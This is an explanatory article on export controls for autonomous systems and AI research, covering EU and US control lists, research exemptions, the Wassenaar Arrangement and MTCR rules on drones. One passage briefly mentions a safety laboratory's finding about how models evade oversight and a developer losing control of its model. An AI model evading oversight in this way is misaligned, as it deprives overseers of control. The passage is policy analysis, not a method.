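# International export standards for autonomous systems and their coordination with controls on AI research

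## What export controls are and how they apply to autonomous systems and AI research

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign country or person. These rules cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. *Export Control*, a course unit by Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), traces the practice back to a Roman edict of 419 that set the death penalty for teaching barbarian tribes to build ships, and to Charlemagne's ban of 805 on selling swords and chainmail to his enemies. Today's licensing systems developed mainly between the 1930s and the end of the Cold War. Since 2022, governments have extended them to some of the chips, models and knowledge that AI research depends on.

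An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a survey submarine that plots its own course and an autonomous weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Software makes these choices, and a growing share of that software descends from general AI research. This raises the questions of whether states can adopt the same export rules for autonomous systems and whether they can coordinate those rules with controls on AI research, including research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and AGI safety research aims to keep highly capable general AI systems under control and free of harmful behaviour.

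### Lists, thresholds and licences

A control list sets out the items that need a licence and describes each by technical thresholds. The European Union's list, in the version that the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) brought into force that November, fills most of a 251-page document. It has ten categories, from 0 (nuclear) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion), and each category has five parts: equipment, test and production gear, materials, software, and technology. The code 8A001 thus stands for a piece of marine equipment, and 8D001 for the software that goes with marine equipment. The entries for unmanned vehicles look like this:

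| Vehicle and entry | What triggers the licence | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, 9A012 | Design for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight, plus either an endurance of one hour or more, or an endurance of 30 to 60 minutes and stable flight in gusts of 46.3 km/h | None |
| Drone, 9A112 | A range of 300 km; or a spraying system of more than 20 litres on a drone that flies itself or flies beyond direct vision under a human operator | An alternative to remote piloting |
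| Unmanned submersible, 8A001.c.1 | Design for deciding a course without real-time human assistance; or an acoustic data or command link | Sufficient alone |
| Tethered unmanned submersible, 8A001.c.2 | Design for depths beyond 1,000 m, plus either listed thrusters or a fibre-optic data link | None |

Autonomy can determine whether an underwater vehicle is controlled, but controls on drones depend mostly on other features, such as endurance and range. A civilian drone that can navigate itself for up to 25 minutes falls outside both drone entries if it has no sprayer and its range is below 300 kilometres, a threshold taken from the Missile Technology Control Regime, the 1987 arrangement for missiles and unmanned aircraft. A remotely piloted drone that can fly for an hour beyond its operator's sight needs a licence. The drone controls use endurance because an engineer can calculate it for still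 air at sea level, as the drone entry prescribes, and a licensing officer can check the figure, whereas autonomy has no agreed unit. The meaning of autonomy also varies within the list. For crewed submarines, "operate autonomously" means cruising fully submerged without a snorkel or support vessel, regardless of who makes the decisions.

An exporter whose product meets a threshold applies to its national authority for a licence. Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, the authority can issue an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one end user, or a global licence, which lets one exporter send a type of item to several buyers or countries. General licences are open to every exporter who meets their conditions, but only for certain destinations. When an application needs individual scrutiny, officials look at who will hold the item (the end user) and what it is for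 (the end use), since the same drone can map a wheat field or direct artillery.

Thresholds leave gaps, and states fill some of them with catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items based on their end user or end use. The European catch-all has three main triggers: use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them; military end use in a country under an arms embargo; and use as parts for military goods that left the Union without proper permission. An exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it of such a use. An exporter who already knows of one must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence where the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

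These triggers are narrower than the name "catch-all" suggests. For example, none of them applies when a European company sells an unlisted, general-purpose vision model to a conventional arms maker in a country under no embargo. A separate provision covers unlisted surveillance tools meant for repression or serious human rights violations, and individual states can add national controls.

### Exports that cross no border post

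Much of what matters for AI can be exported without a physical shipment. An intangible transfer is an export of software or knowledge by download, email, remote access or conversation. Under European Union rules, sending controlled software or technology outside the customs territory by fax, telephone or email is an export. So is making it available electronically to someone outside the territory, or describing controlled technology to them over the telephone. A researcher in Lyon who puts a listed program in a shared folder that a colleague in São Paulo can open has exported it, even if the colleague never opens it.

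Customs officers can't see any of this. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who has examined how export controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and models, points out that enforcement has to rely on investigation, such as audits that use digital forensics. He adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

The United States also treats some disclosures within its own territory as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American dual-use controls. Under its *§ 734.13 Export* (2025), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. The rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program. A foreign engineer in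 a California laboratory may therefore run a controlled program even if the laboratory would need a licence to show that engineer the source code. BIS's *Deemed exports* exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States. It also describes a "deemed re-export", in which a firm abroad releases American technology to an employee from a third country. The firm must first obtain any licence that an export to that country would require.

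European law has a similar rule with a different test. Its definition of technical assistance includes help given to a resident of a third country who is temporarily in the Union. This doesn't cover an Indian citizen who lives and works in Munich, whereas the American rule does cover an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa in Boston. Two laboratories that do the same work under the same control lists can therefore have different duties towards the same colleague.

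### When AI counts as controlled software or technology

Control lists define "software" and "technology" separately. In the European Commission's text, software is a collection of programs fixed in any tangible medium. Technology is the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, and it may take the form of skills and training as well as diagrams, models, formulae and algorithms. "Development" includes design research and the testing of prototypes, so the controls extend to early laboratory work.

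A trained AI model fits neither definition neatly. It consists of an architecture and model weights, the learned numbers at its core, which anyone can copy like any other file. SIPRI's Brockmann concludes that models, and the algorithms and data behind them, may fall under either definition. The outcome in a particular case usually depends on one of two phrases.

For software, the phrase is "specially designed or modified". The marine section, for example, covers software specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of listed marine equipment. The European list uses the phrase throughout but has no entry for it among its definitions. American law does define "specially designed", and BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* helps exporters apply the definition to exports since October 2013. The definition works by "catch" and "release". A finished product is caught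 if its properties make it "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the list entry. According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs*, a finished product that fails this test immediately falls outside the definition. Parts and software are mostly assessed under a separate catch paragraph. Brockmann reports that some states interpret the concept strictly and others leniently. Two countries can therefore use identical lists and still control different programs.

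For technology, the key term is "required", which covers only the portion of the information that is peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. Whether information is controlled therefore depends on the threshold in the equipment entry, which gives odd results for AI. If a method lets an unmanned submarine decide its own course, which is the controlled function, unpublished design information for the method is "required" technology and stays under control even if someone wants it for an unlisted machine. A method by which a drone recognises vehicles on the ground is different, because the drone is listed for its endurance and the method adds nothing to endurance. The method is not "required" under that entry, however much an army would value it. It could still be controlled by another route, for example as software specially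 designed for the drone, or under the munitions lists, which have their own entries for software and technology.

Brockmann applies the two phrases to each stage of development, from basic algorithm to trained model. Basic machine-learning algorithms serve so many purposes that they would mostly fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is controlled. Training data provides more evidence of a model's purpose as people select, label and structure it, and the trained model provides the most. Arms makers often commission their own proprietary data sets, which makes classification easier. Off-the-shelf models built for wide use are harder to classify, and a buyer can place one inside a weapon. Brockmann doubts that controls could cover all transfers of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

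### The exemption for published and basic research

Technology that passes the "required" test is still exempt from control if it is already public or belongs to basic science. The European list treats information as "in the public domain" when it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. It defines "basic scientific research" as experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, or if it is on unrestricted retail sale and users can install it without much help, though the retail exemption has exceptions, mainly for encryption.

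Export controls generally exclude published information and basic research, partly for practical reasons. Requiring a licence for a paper that anyone can read would not keep it from a foreign army, but it would burden everyone at home who cites it. Basic research also has no definite product whose military value an official could assess, and it advances through exchange with colleagues abroad. The American policy goes back to a presidential directive, NSDD 189. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, still refers to the directive.

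The American exemption differs in emphasis from the European one. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2025) excludes such technology and software from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Research with practical aims can still qualify. Sponsor review is acceptable if it serves only to protect a patent or prevent inadvertent disclosure of the sponsor's own proprietary information. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a journal need not accept the work. The Berkeley guidance adds that a project loses the exclusion if it accepts citizenship-based limits on who may join the team.

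Suppose a university group writes a planner that lets an underwater vehicle choose its course, and emails the unfinished code to a partner in Brazil before publication. Under the American wording, the code is outside export control if the group means to publish it without restriction. Under the European wording, the group probably needs a licence to send it, because the code is software specially designed for a listed vehicle, it is not yet public, and the exemption for basic research covers technology but does not appear in the note on software. Once the group posts the code openly, neither set of rules controls it.

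This exemption is the main legal gap between export controls and research. The gap is wide for AI because researchers publish much of their work and share basic algorithms freely. The exemption depends on whether a method is publicly available, regardless of how dangerous it is, so export law does not cover the most widely copied version of a harmful technique.

Under the BIS rule, research results that a company decides to keep proprietary become subject to the regulations if they are otherwise within scope. Whether sharing them requires a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. A laboratory doing AGI safety research might withhold a finding about how models evade oversight because it might help a wrongdoer. The laboratory would then lose the exemption it would have kept by publishing, and may need permission to show the finding to a safety researcher overseas.

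The research exemption has never covered equipment. A chip that meets a control-list threshold needs an export licence even if the buyer wants it for pure mathematics, and controlled technology stays controlled when researchers receive it for use in their work. A government that wants to slow AI research abroad without restricting publication will therefore restrict hardware first.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

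Export controls fail when a buyer can get the same item from another country, so states have long tried to coordinate them. The main Western body for this during the Cold War was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1950. It kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, from 1957, from China. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes CoCom as a committee of 17 states that had no treaty or charter and about 30 staff in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Any member could veto a change to the lists.

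With the Cold War over, CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the arrangement's own history, Russia and four central European states joined those talks in September 1995. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus. When it resumed in July, 33 founding states agreed on a basic text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), and the new lists took effect that November. The members now included Russia, the heir of CoCom's chief target, so the *Initial Elements* promises that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive dual-use goods, a phrase that lets each member decide which states are a concern.

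The Wassenaar Arrangement is a multilateral regime, an informal group of states that agree on common control lists and enforce them through their own laws. Its 42 members, listed in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and most of the European Union, but not China. A plenary meets in Vienna once a year, usually in December, and experts prepare the list changes beforehand. All decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a change to the common lists, as Russia has done repeatedly since 2022. Each government has discretion over how it applies what the group has agreed. The founding text therefore only partly supports NTI's profile, which contrasts the arrangement with CoCom and describes it as having no veto over list revisions.

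The lists have no legal force until countries adopt them in national law. In December 2025 the members deleted the entries for underwater vision and light systems, which they now considered to have no military significance. The European list published three weeks earlier still contained both entries, and the deletion did not by itself remove the licence requirement for European exporters.

Licensing is even less subject to common control. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text makes each decision to allow or refuse a sale "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members notify one another when they refuse a licence for a sale to a non-member. They report refusals for ordinary dual-use items in summary twice a year, and refusals for sensitive items individually within 60 days. A refusal does not bind other members. If one of them approves an essentially identical sale within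 three years of the refusal, it must report the approval within 60 days, so the goods may arrive before other members learn of the sale.

### What "the same rules" and "controls on research" can mean

Harmonisation comes in three degrees, and proposals often shift between them. The mildest is common lists, under which every state requires a licence for the same items at the same thresholds. Wassenaar aims at this but achieves it only roughly, given the differences over "specially designed". Common licensing is more demanding because states would also have to reach the same decision on the same sale, so that a buyer refused in Berlin could not succeed in Seoul. Wassenaar's notices of refusals are only a step towards this. The most demanding degree is a binding treaty with verification, under which states accept legal duties and let others check their compliance.

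A legally binding treaty does not always come with verification. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is legally binding and has 116 parties, more than the Wassenaar Arrangement has members. Parties must run national control systems and refuse arms transfers in defined circumstances, such as when they know the weapons will be used in genocide. But the treaty depends largely on states' own reports, and Héau and colleagues find that reporting is in decline and that parties interpret its provisions differently. Russia has not signed the treaty and the United States has signed but not ratified it, so it leaves out two of the exporters that matter most for autonomous weapons.

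"Controls on AI research" can also mean two things. The first is limits on who may receive the chips, model weights, unpublished findings or training that research uses and produces. Export law can impose these limits, subject to the exemptions described above, because each such case involves a foreign country or a foreign person. The second is limits on conduct, which ban certain research or require permission for it. Export law can't impose these, because an American company with an all-American staff can train a model of any size in the United States without making an export, and the same is true of a Chinese company in China.

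The distinction matters for AGI safety because limits on spread and limits on conduct address different risks. Limits on spread can help keep a dangerous model from a rival state or a terrorist group. They do little to prevent a developer from losing control of its own model, and a licence requirement may keep foreign safety researchers from examining the weights. Limits on conduct would need domestic regulation or a treaty on AI development, with a way to monitor what happens inside laboratories, which no export regime has.

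## 1987 to 2025: missile rules applied to drones, and the attempt at a common drone standard

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the export rule that has mattered most for large military drones, began as an agreement about missiles. In 1983 a group of large industrialised states opened secret talks on stopping the spread of nuclear-capable missiles. In April 1987 Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the resulting regime. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, it has a common list, decides by consensus and leaves licensing to its members, known as partners. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) counts 35 partners and finds that admissions have largely stalled since the early 2000s, with the notable exception of India in 2016.

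Russia and Turkey belong to the regime, but China and Israel, both major drone exporters, do not. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without joining, and Israel has given the United States a similar pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. China applied to join in 2004, but the members doubted how well it controlled its own exporters and have never admitted it.

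### How the missile rule works

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, a licensing officer first places the item in one of two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets, and the facilities that produce them. Exports of these items face "a strong presumption to deny", whatever their purpose, and a government may approve them only on "rare occasions". It must first obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government to use the item only as stated and not to modify, copy or pass it on without consent. The exporting government also takes responsibility for ensuring that the buyer complies. It may not approve the export of a Category I production facility "until further notice".

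Category II covers everything else on the regime's control list, called the annex. It includes complete unmanned aircraft with a range of 300 km or more (whatever their payload), certain other drones, and many components, materials and pieces of test equipment. There is normally no presumption of denial for these items, and officials judge each sale on its merits. They consider six factors, including the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and the risk that terrorists will obtain the item. If they conclude that the buyer intends to use any listed item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial still applies.

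The guidelines also treat any system that contains a Category I item as Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. This stops an exporter from hiding a sensitive part inside an ordinary product. The guidelines are a political commitment without legal force, and each decision remains the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

A drone can trade payload for range, and governments must take this into account when they apply the two thresholds. The MTCR Annex Handbook (2017), which the US government produces for licensing officers, defines both terms. Payload is all the mass that a drone can carry or deliver and does not use to stay in the air, so cameras and recovery parachutes count as well as bombs. Range is the greatest distance that the drone can fly one way, with full tanks, in still air and on its most fuel-efficient flight profile, regardless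 of the reach of the operator's radio link.

Suppose a company advertises a drone that carries 600 kg for 250 km. The drone (an invented one) weighs 2,100 kg empty, can take off at up to 3,000 kg and has tanks for 400 kg of fuel. With 600 kg of payload on board, the weight limit leaves room for only 300 kg of fuel. An official can estimate what happens with a lighter load from the Breguet range equation, a standard formula in aircraft design:

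range = K × ln(mass at take-off ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

K stands for the combined efficiency of the engine and airframe. The advertised figures give K = 250 ÷ ln(3,000 ÷ 2,700), or about 2,373 km, and the rest follows:

| Payload | Fuel | Estimated range | Meets both Category I thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kg | 300 kg | 250 km | No |
| 540 kg | 360 kg | 303 km | Yes |
| 500 kg | 400 kg | 340 km | Yes |

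The drone's advertised range is below the 300 km threshold used in both categories. Once the official accounts for the trade-off between range and payload, the unmodified aircraft belongs in Category I and faces a strong presumption of denial.

The case is harder if the tanks hold only 300 kg of fuel. Removing 100 kg of payload would increase the drone's range to only 259 km, so its classification would depend on how easily the buyer could fit another tank. Under the MTCR handbook, officials should consider "other modifications" as well as extra fuel, but there is no limit on how much work a modification may involve, so two partners could classify the same drone differently.

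### Why a missile rule caught large drones

In 1987 militaries used drones mainly as one-way targets for testing missile accuracy and for very short surveillance flights. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an article by three political scientists reprinted in Majalla, gives this as the reason the regime's founders grouped drones with missiles. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* likewise explains that people at the time expected drones to be another kind of delivery vehicle.

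The guidelines cover delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", which excludes an F-16 fighter even though it can carry well over 500 kg for well over 300 km. A drone with the same capability would fall under Category I, the strictest category. The handbook identifies reusability as the critical difference between a cruise missile and other drones, which have landing gear and larger wings because they are meant to return. But the Category I entry lists cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones together, regardless of whether they are reusable. Large drones that weigh between 2,500 and 12,500 kg at take-off and can fly for 24 to 48 hours therefore fell into a category meant for nuclear delivery.

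The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds also apply regardless of autonomy. A drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km is in Category I whether it follows a pre-programmed route or takes commands from a pilot at a ground station. A small drone that finds and attacks targets by itself is outside Category I if it cannot carry 500 kg. Autonomy affects some other missile-related controls, such as the European entry for spraying drones described earlier, but it does not affect whether the presumption of denial applies.

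Software comes under Category I when a developer has specially designed or modified it to coordinate more than one subsystem of a Category I aircraft. This covers programs that convert a crewed aircraft to fly without a pilot. The annex defines "specially designed" narrowly, and quite differently from the US definition described earlier. Equipment or software is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use, which would exclude a general-purpose flight planner. The definition of "modified" is broader and covers software that someone has intentionally changed to fit a specified purpose, even if it remains suitable for others. A general planner could therefore remain uncontrolled until an engineer adapts it to coordinate the engine, controls and sensors of one large drone.

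### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

The MTCR restricts drones based on whether they could deliver a weapon of mass destruction. It does much less to address buyers who want to fire conventional missiles at insurgents or political opponents. The Obama administration first tried to fill that gap on its own, with the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). The policy required buyers to respect international law and barred them from using American drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. The administration also announced that it would seek international standards.

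The first product was the U.S. State Department's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled UAVs* (2016), published that October. It runs to about a page and covers drones that carry weapons or have equipment unique to launching them, regardless of range or payload. The signatories recognised five principles:

- International law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to the use of armed drones.
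- Exports should be in line with existing arms control and disarmament norms.
- Exporters should follow the principles of the existing control regimes and take into account how well the recipient has kept its international commitments.
- Voluntary transparency about exports is important, including reports through existing mechanisms "where appropriate".
- The signatories will keep discussing how states transfer and use these systems.

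The declaration contains no list, threshold, duty to refuse a sale or procedure for checking compliance, so a government could sign it without changing any licensing decisions. A preamble adds that none of the principles should undermine any state's legitimate interest in producing, exporting or acquiring armed drones. The declaration also has no separate provision for drones that select targets by themselves.

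This made it easy to join. The first 45 signatories included the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but also Malawi, Paraguay and the Seychelles, and the total later reached 53. The most important exporters were harder to persuade. VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones* reported at the time that France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China had not signed. Turkey was not among the first 45 either. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) notes that the United Arab Emirates, an important buyer, also stayed out.

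Critics faulted the declaration for different reasons. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, called the effort "both desirable and needed" in a statement that Jensen quotes, but thought it set too low a bar for responsible transfer and use. Lin-Greenberg (2016), in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, feared that it would hold back American sales without limiting the spread of drones. Buyers refused by the United States could turn to China or Israel, and Jordan had reportedly already sought Chinese drones after American refusals. He concluded that an agreement would have to include all the major suppliers to have a significant effect.

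Both objections can be valid. A stricter text would have addressed Stohl's complaint, but it would have given the absent exporters even less reason to sign and widened the commercial gap that worried Lin-Greenberg.

Washington planned talks from early 2017 on turning the principles into detailed standards. That September, Amnesty International and other organisations asked the participating states for clear commitments rather than principles, and for a process to review how states carried them out. Neither materialised. *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*, from the Center for Public Integrity, reports that the discussions "bore no fruit" and that China never agreed to take part. The talks seem to have faded gradually, since in July 2020 Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, still described the standards as under negotiation.

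There is little public evidence about why the talks stalled, but two causes are plausible. One is that participants had little to gain from accepting limits while the largest suppliers outside the talks remained free to sell, a problem Lin-Greenberg had identified before the talks began. The other is that the United States, which had proposed the common standard, began trying to loosen its own export restrictions. In April 2018 the Trump administration replaced the 2015 policy, and the U.S. State Department listed more trade opportunities for American companies first among the new policy's five objectives.

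### The reinterpretation of July 2020

The United States first tried to change the MTCR's rules from within, presenting a paper at the 2017 plenary and formally proposing in March 2018 to move slower drones into Category II. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes more than two years of diplomacy, including five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries. Many partners supported the idea, and American officials revised it repeatedly to meet objections. But one partner can block a change, and Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some". He pointedly referred to a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" as the sort of country that could hold up what he considered a sensible reform.

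On 24 July 2020 the United States announced unilaterally that it would treat certain Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h as Category II. Sales would still need case-by-case approval, and the stricter Category I treatment would continue for cruise missiles, advanced combat drones and production facilities. The Commerce Department added the change to its dual-use rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

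The 800 km/h limit reflects the typical speeds of drones and cruise missiles. According to the MTCR handbook, most drones cruise at 360 to 640 km/h, and cruise missiles typically fly just below 900 km/h. But the handbook also gives about 610 km/h as the low end for cruise missiles, so there is still considerable overlap. This is presumably why the American proposal excluded cruise missiles by name as well as by speed. The proposal also defined "cruise missile", which the annex did not. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that faster delivery vehicles are widely regarded as more effective, but finds the speed limit's likely effect on the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons unclear.

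Ford argued that the guidelines never banned Category I sales. They set a presumption against them, which can be overcome, just as evidence can overcome the presumption that a defendant is innocent. On his reading, the United States was only explaining when it would consider the presumption overcome. The text does allow exceptions, but only on "rare occasions", and it applies the presumption to transfers "regardless of their purpose". The presumption was most of what Category I added. The American policy still reviewed sales individually, but it removed the presumption in advance for a whole class of aircraft instead of deciding in each case whether it had been overcome.

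He argued on both commercial and strategic grounds that the presumption shut partners out of a growing market in drones that posed little nuclear risk, and left it to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. If American firms won some of those sales, he argued, more of the world's drones would come with end-use conditions and monitoring. Two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, give this some support, since they played down the danger that buyers would turn such drones into cruise missiles.

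Stohl objected that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints" (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*), and Senator Bob Menendez predicted that it would lead to more sales of deadly weapons to human rights abusers. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had argued in February 2018 that if ordinary military usefulness justified looser rules for drones, it could justify looser rules for missiles too, because conventional armed forces increasingly rely on ballistic and cruise missiles.

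Stohl also doubted the commercial case, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Sales figures so far support her view. Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) records 69 sales of armed military drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or about six sales. According to the dataset's summary, the United States rarely exported armed drones even after July 2020.

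Turkey's lead counts against the claim that the MTCR caused the United States to lose the market, because Turkey is a partner in the regime and has accepted the same guidelines. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, weighs about 700 kg fully loaded and can carry far less than a 500 kg payload. Turkey succeeded under the rules with a smaller, cheaper product and, according to CNAS, with short delivery times and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

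China fits the argument better. It is outside the regime, and the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name it as an exporter of Category I drones, though China says its export models fall just below the threshold. Three years is also a short period in the arms trade, and the United States has other reasons to refuse a sale, including human rights and fear of losing technology. The figures show that the presumption of denial was at most one obstacle among several.

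### The reinterpretation of September 2025

The loosening soon extended beyond slow drones. In January 2025 President Biden told federal agencies to be more flexible about exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles to partners with strong export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New guidance for missile technology exports* explains. Exports of complete production facilities remained prohibited. Seven years after Van Diepen's warning, the precedent had carried over to missiles within American policy, which partly vindicates him, although Biden limited the change to selected countries.

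On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. It would judge each sale under the general policy on conventional arms transfers, which takes non-proliferation into account. The announcement, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, includes no speed limit. In *MTCR Reform* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the center's Tom Karako called the 2020 policy "a halfway house" and took the new one to mean that the United States would treat all drones as aircraft.

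Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the reinterpretation allowed the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones that Saudi Arabia had requested that spring. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes a US official who told Reuters that the country would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Some such sales were already possible under the old policy. The United States had approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March, six months before it changed the rule.

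Karako argued that a large drone is an aircraft because it takes off, flies a mission and lands, and that grouping such drones with missiles in 1987 was a mistake of its time. He added that exports would still be controlled without the presumption of denial, because fighter sales come with conditions on human rights and technology security. He also argued that refusing sales had been self-defeating, since it encouraged new suppliers without reducing demand. His colleague Kari Bingen pointed out that foreign sales would give American start-ups revenue for research and mean that the US government was not their only customer.

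The comparison with fighters is reasonable for an MQ-9 but weaker for faster, cheaper drones, which a government may be willing to lose on a one-way mission. The MTCR handbook notes that a drone converted to carry a warhead to its target is in effect a cruise missile for that mission. The 2020 speed limit was a crude way to keep the most missile-like drones under the stricter rule, and the 2025 announcement set no new boundary to replace it.

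Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, called the change long overdue but observed that the administration had not made clear which drones it would export and to whom. They warned that competing with China "is not, in itself, a strategy", and wanted updated non-proliferation standards and a robust oversight mechanism alongside the change.

Karako would go further. He said that drones and missiles alike "just aren't that special" any more, and he supported a bill in Congress that would abolish the strong presumption of denial. His position is coherent, and the aircraft argument leads to it if the premise is military usefulness to allies. It is harder to establish whether other partners will cite the American example, because their meetings are confidential and a government can loosen its practice without announcing a reinterpretation.

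The United States still applies the 1987 threshold to some drone exports but no longer treats it as a reason to refuse others. In January 2026 the Commerce Department let exporters send more long-range civilian drones to allied countries without a licence, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs* explains that drones able to deliver 500 kg to a range of 300 km do not qualify. A further rule easing drone exports took effect on 13 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs*.

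### Whether the regime slowed the spread

The most direct statistical test of the MTCR's effect concerns ballistic missiles. In *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Barkley (2008) estimated how likely each of 119 countries was to procure such missiles between 1967 and 1997. The probability rose, though not linearly, with the number of neighbouring states that already had them. Barkley found that norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the pressure to match armed neighbours.

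The result suggests that a voluntary regime can have some effect, and that the effect is weakest where a state feels threatened. However, the regime's effect is hard to isolate. Only the last decade of the data falls under the regime, and the Soviet Union, which had supplied Scud missiles to its client states, collapsed in the middle of that decade. States that join a non-proliferation regime may also have already been less inclined to spread missiles.

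Mistry's *Beyond the MTCR* concludes that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent the state from eventually developing them. Horowitz (2017) credits the regime with slowing the spread of long-range ballistic missiles, but finds cruise missiles harder to contain and thinks technology has outpaced the rules on drones.

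Researchers have mostly studied which countries want drones and which can get them. Using the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones, Fuhrmann and Horowitz found in *Droning On* (2017) that countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek them. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

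In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it did either. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which they attribute to China's entry into the export market. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, a motive that no export rule addresses.

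The article that Majalla reprinted gives the counts behind this. Before 2011, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. Over the same years, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

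This pattern shows that American restraint did not stop the spread of armed drones, and that restraint by one supplier changed which countries got them. It does not prove that the MTCR failed, as advocates of looser rules often claim, because it cannot show how many countries would have had armed drones without the regime. Only three countries had them before 2011, which left little variation from which to detect an effect of government type in that period. The study tests the effect of China's arrival, not of MTCR membership. American restraint came partly from the regime and partly from national conditions on use, and sales records can't be used to separate their effects.

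Later data show that drones continued to spread through smaller weapons and new suppliers. CNAS identified 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes between 1995 and September 2023. Transfers to African countries averaged about two a year until 2019 and nearly 13 a year from 2020, many of them armed TB2s. Sales of loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive onto a target, accelerated after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Cole, 2025) reports that 48 states operated armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones by March 2025. These sources use different definitions, so their figures do not form a single series. A transfer in the CNAS data can be a sale, a lease or a gift, so the number of transfers is a poor guide to the number of aircraft.

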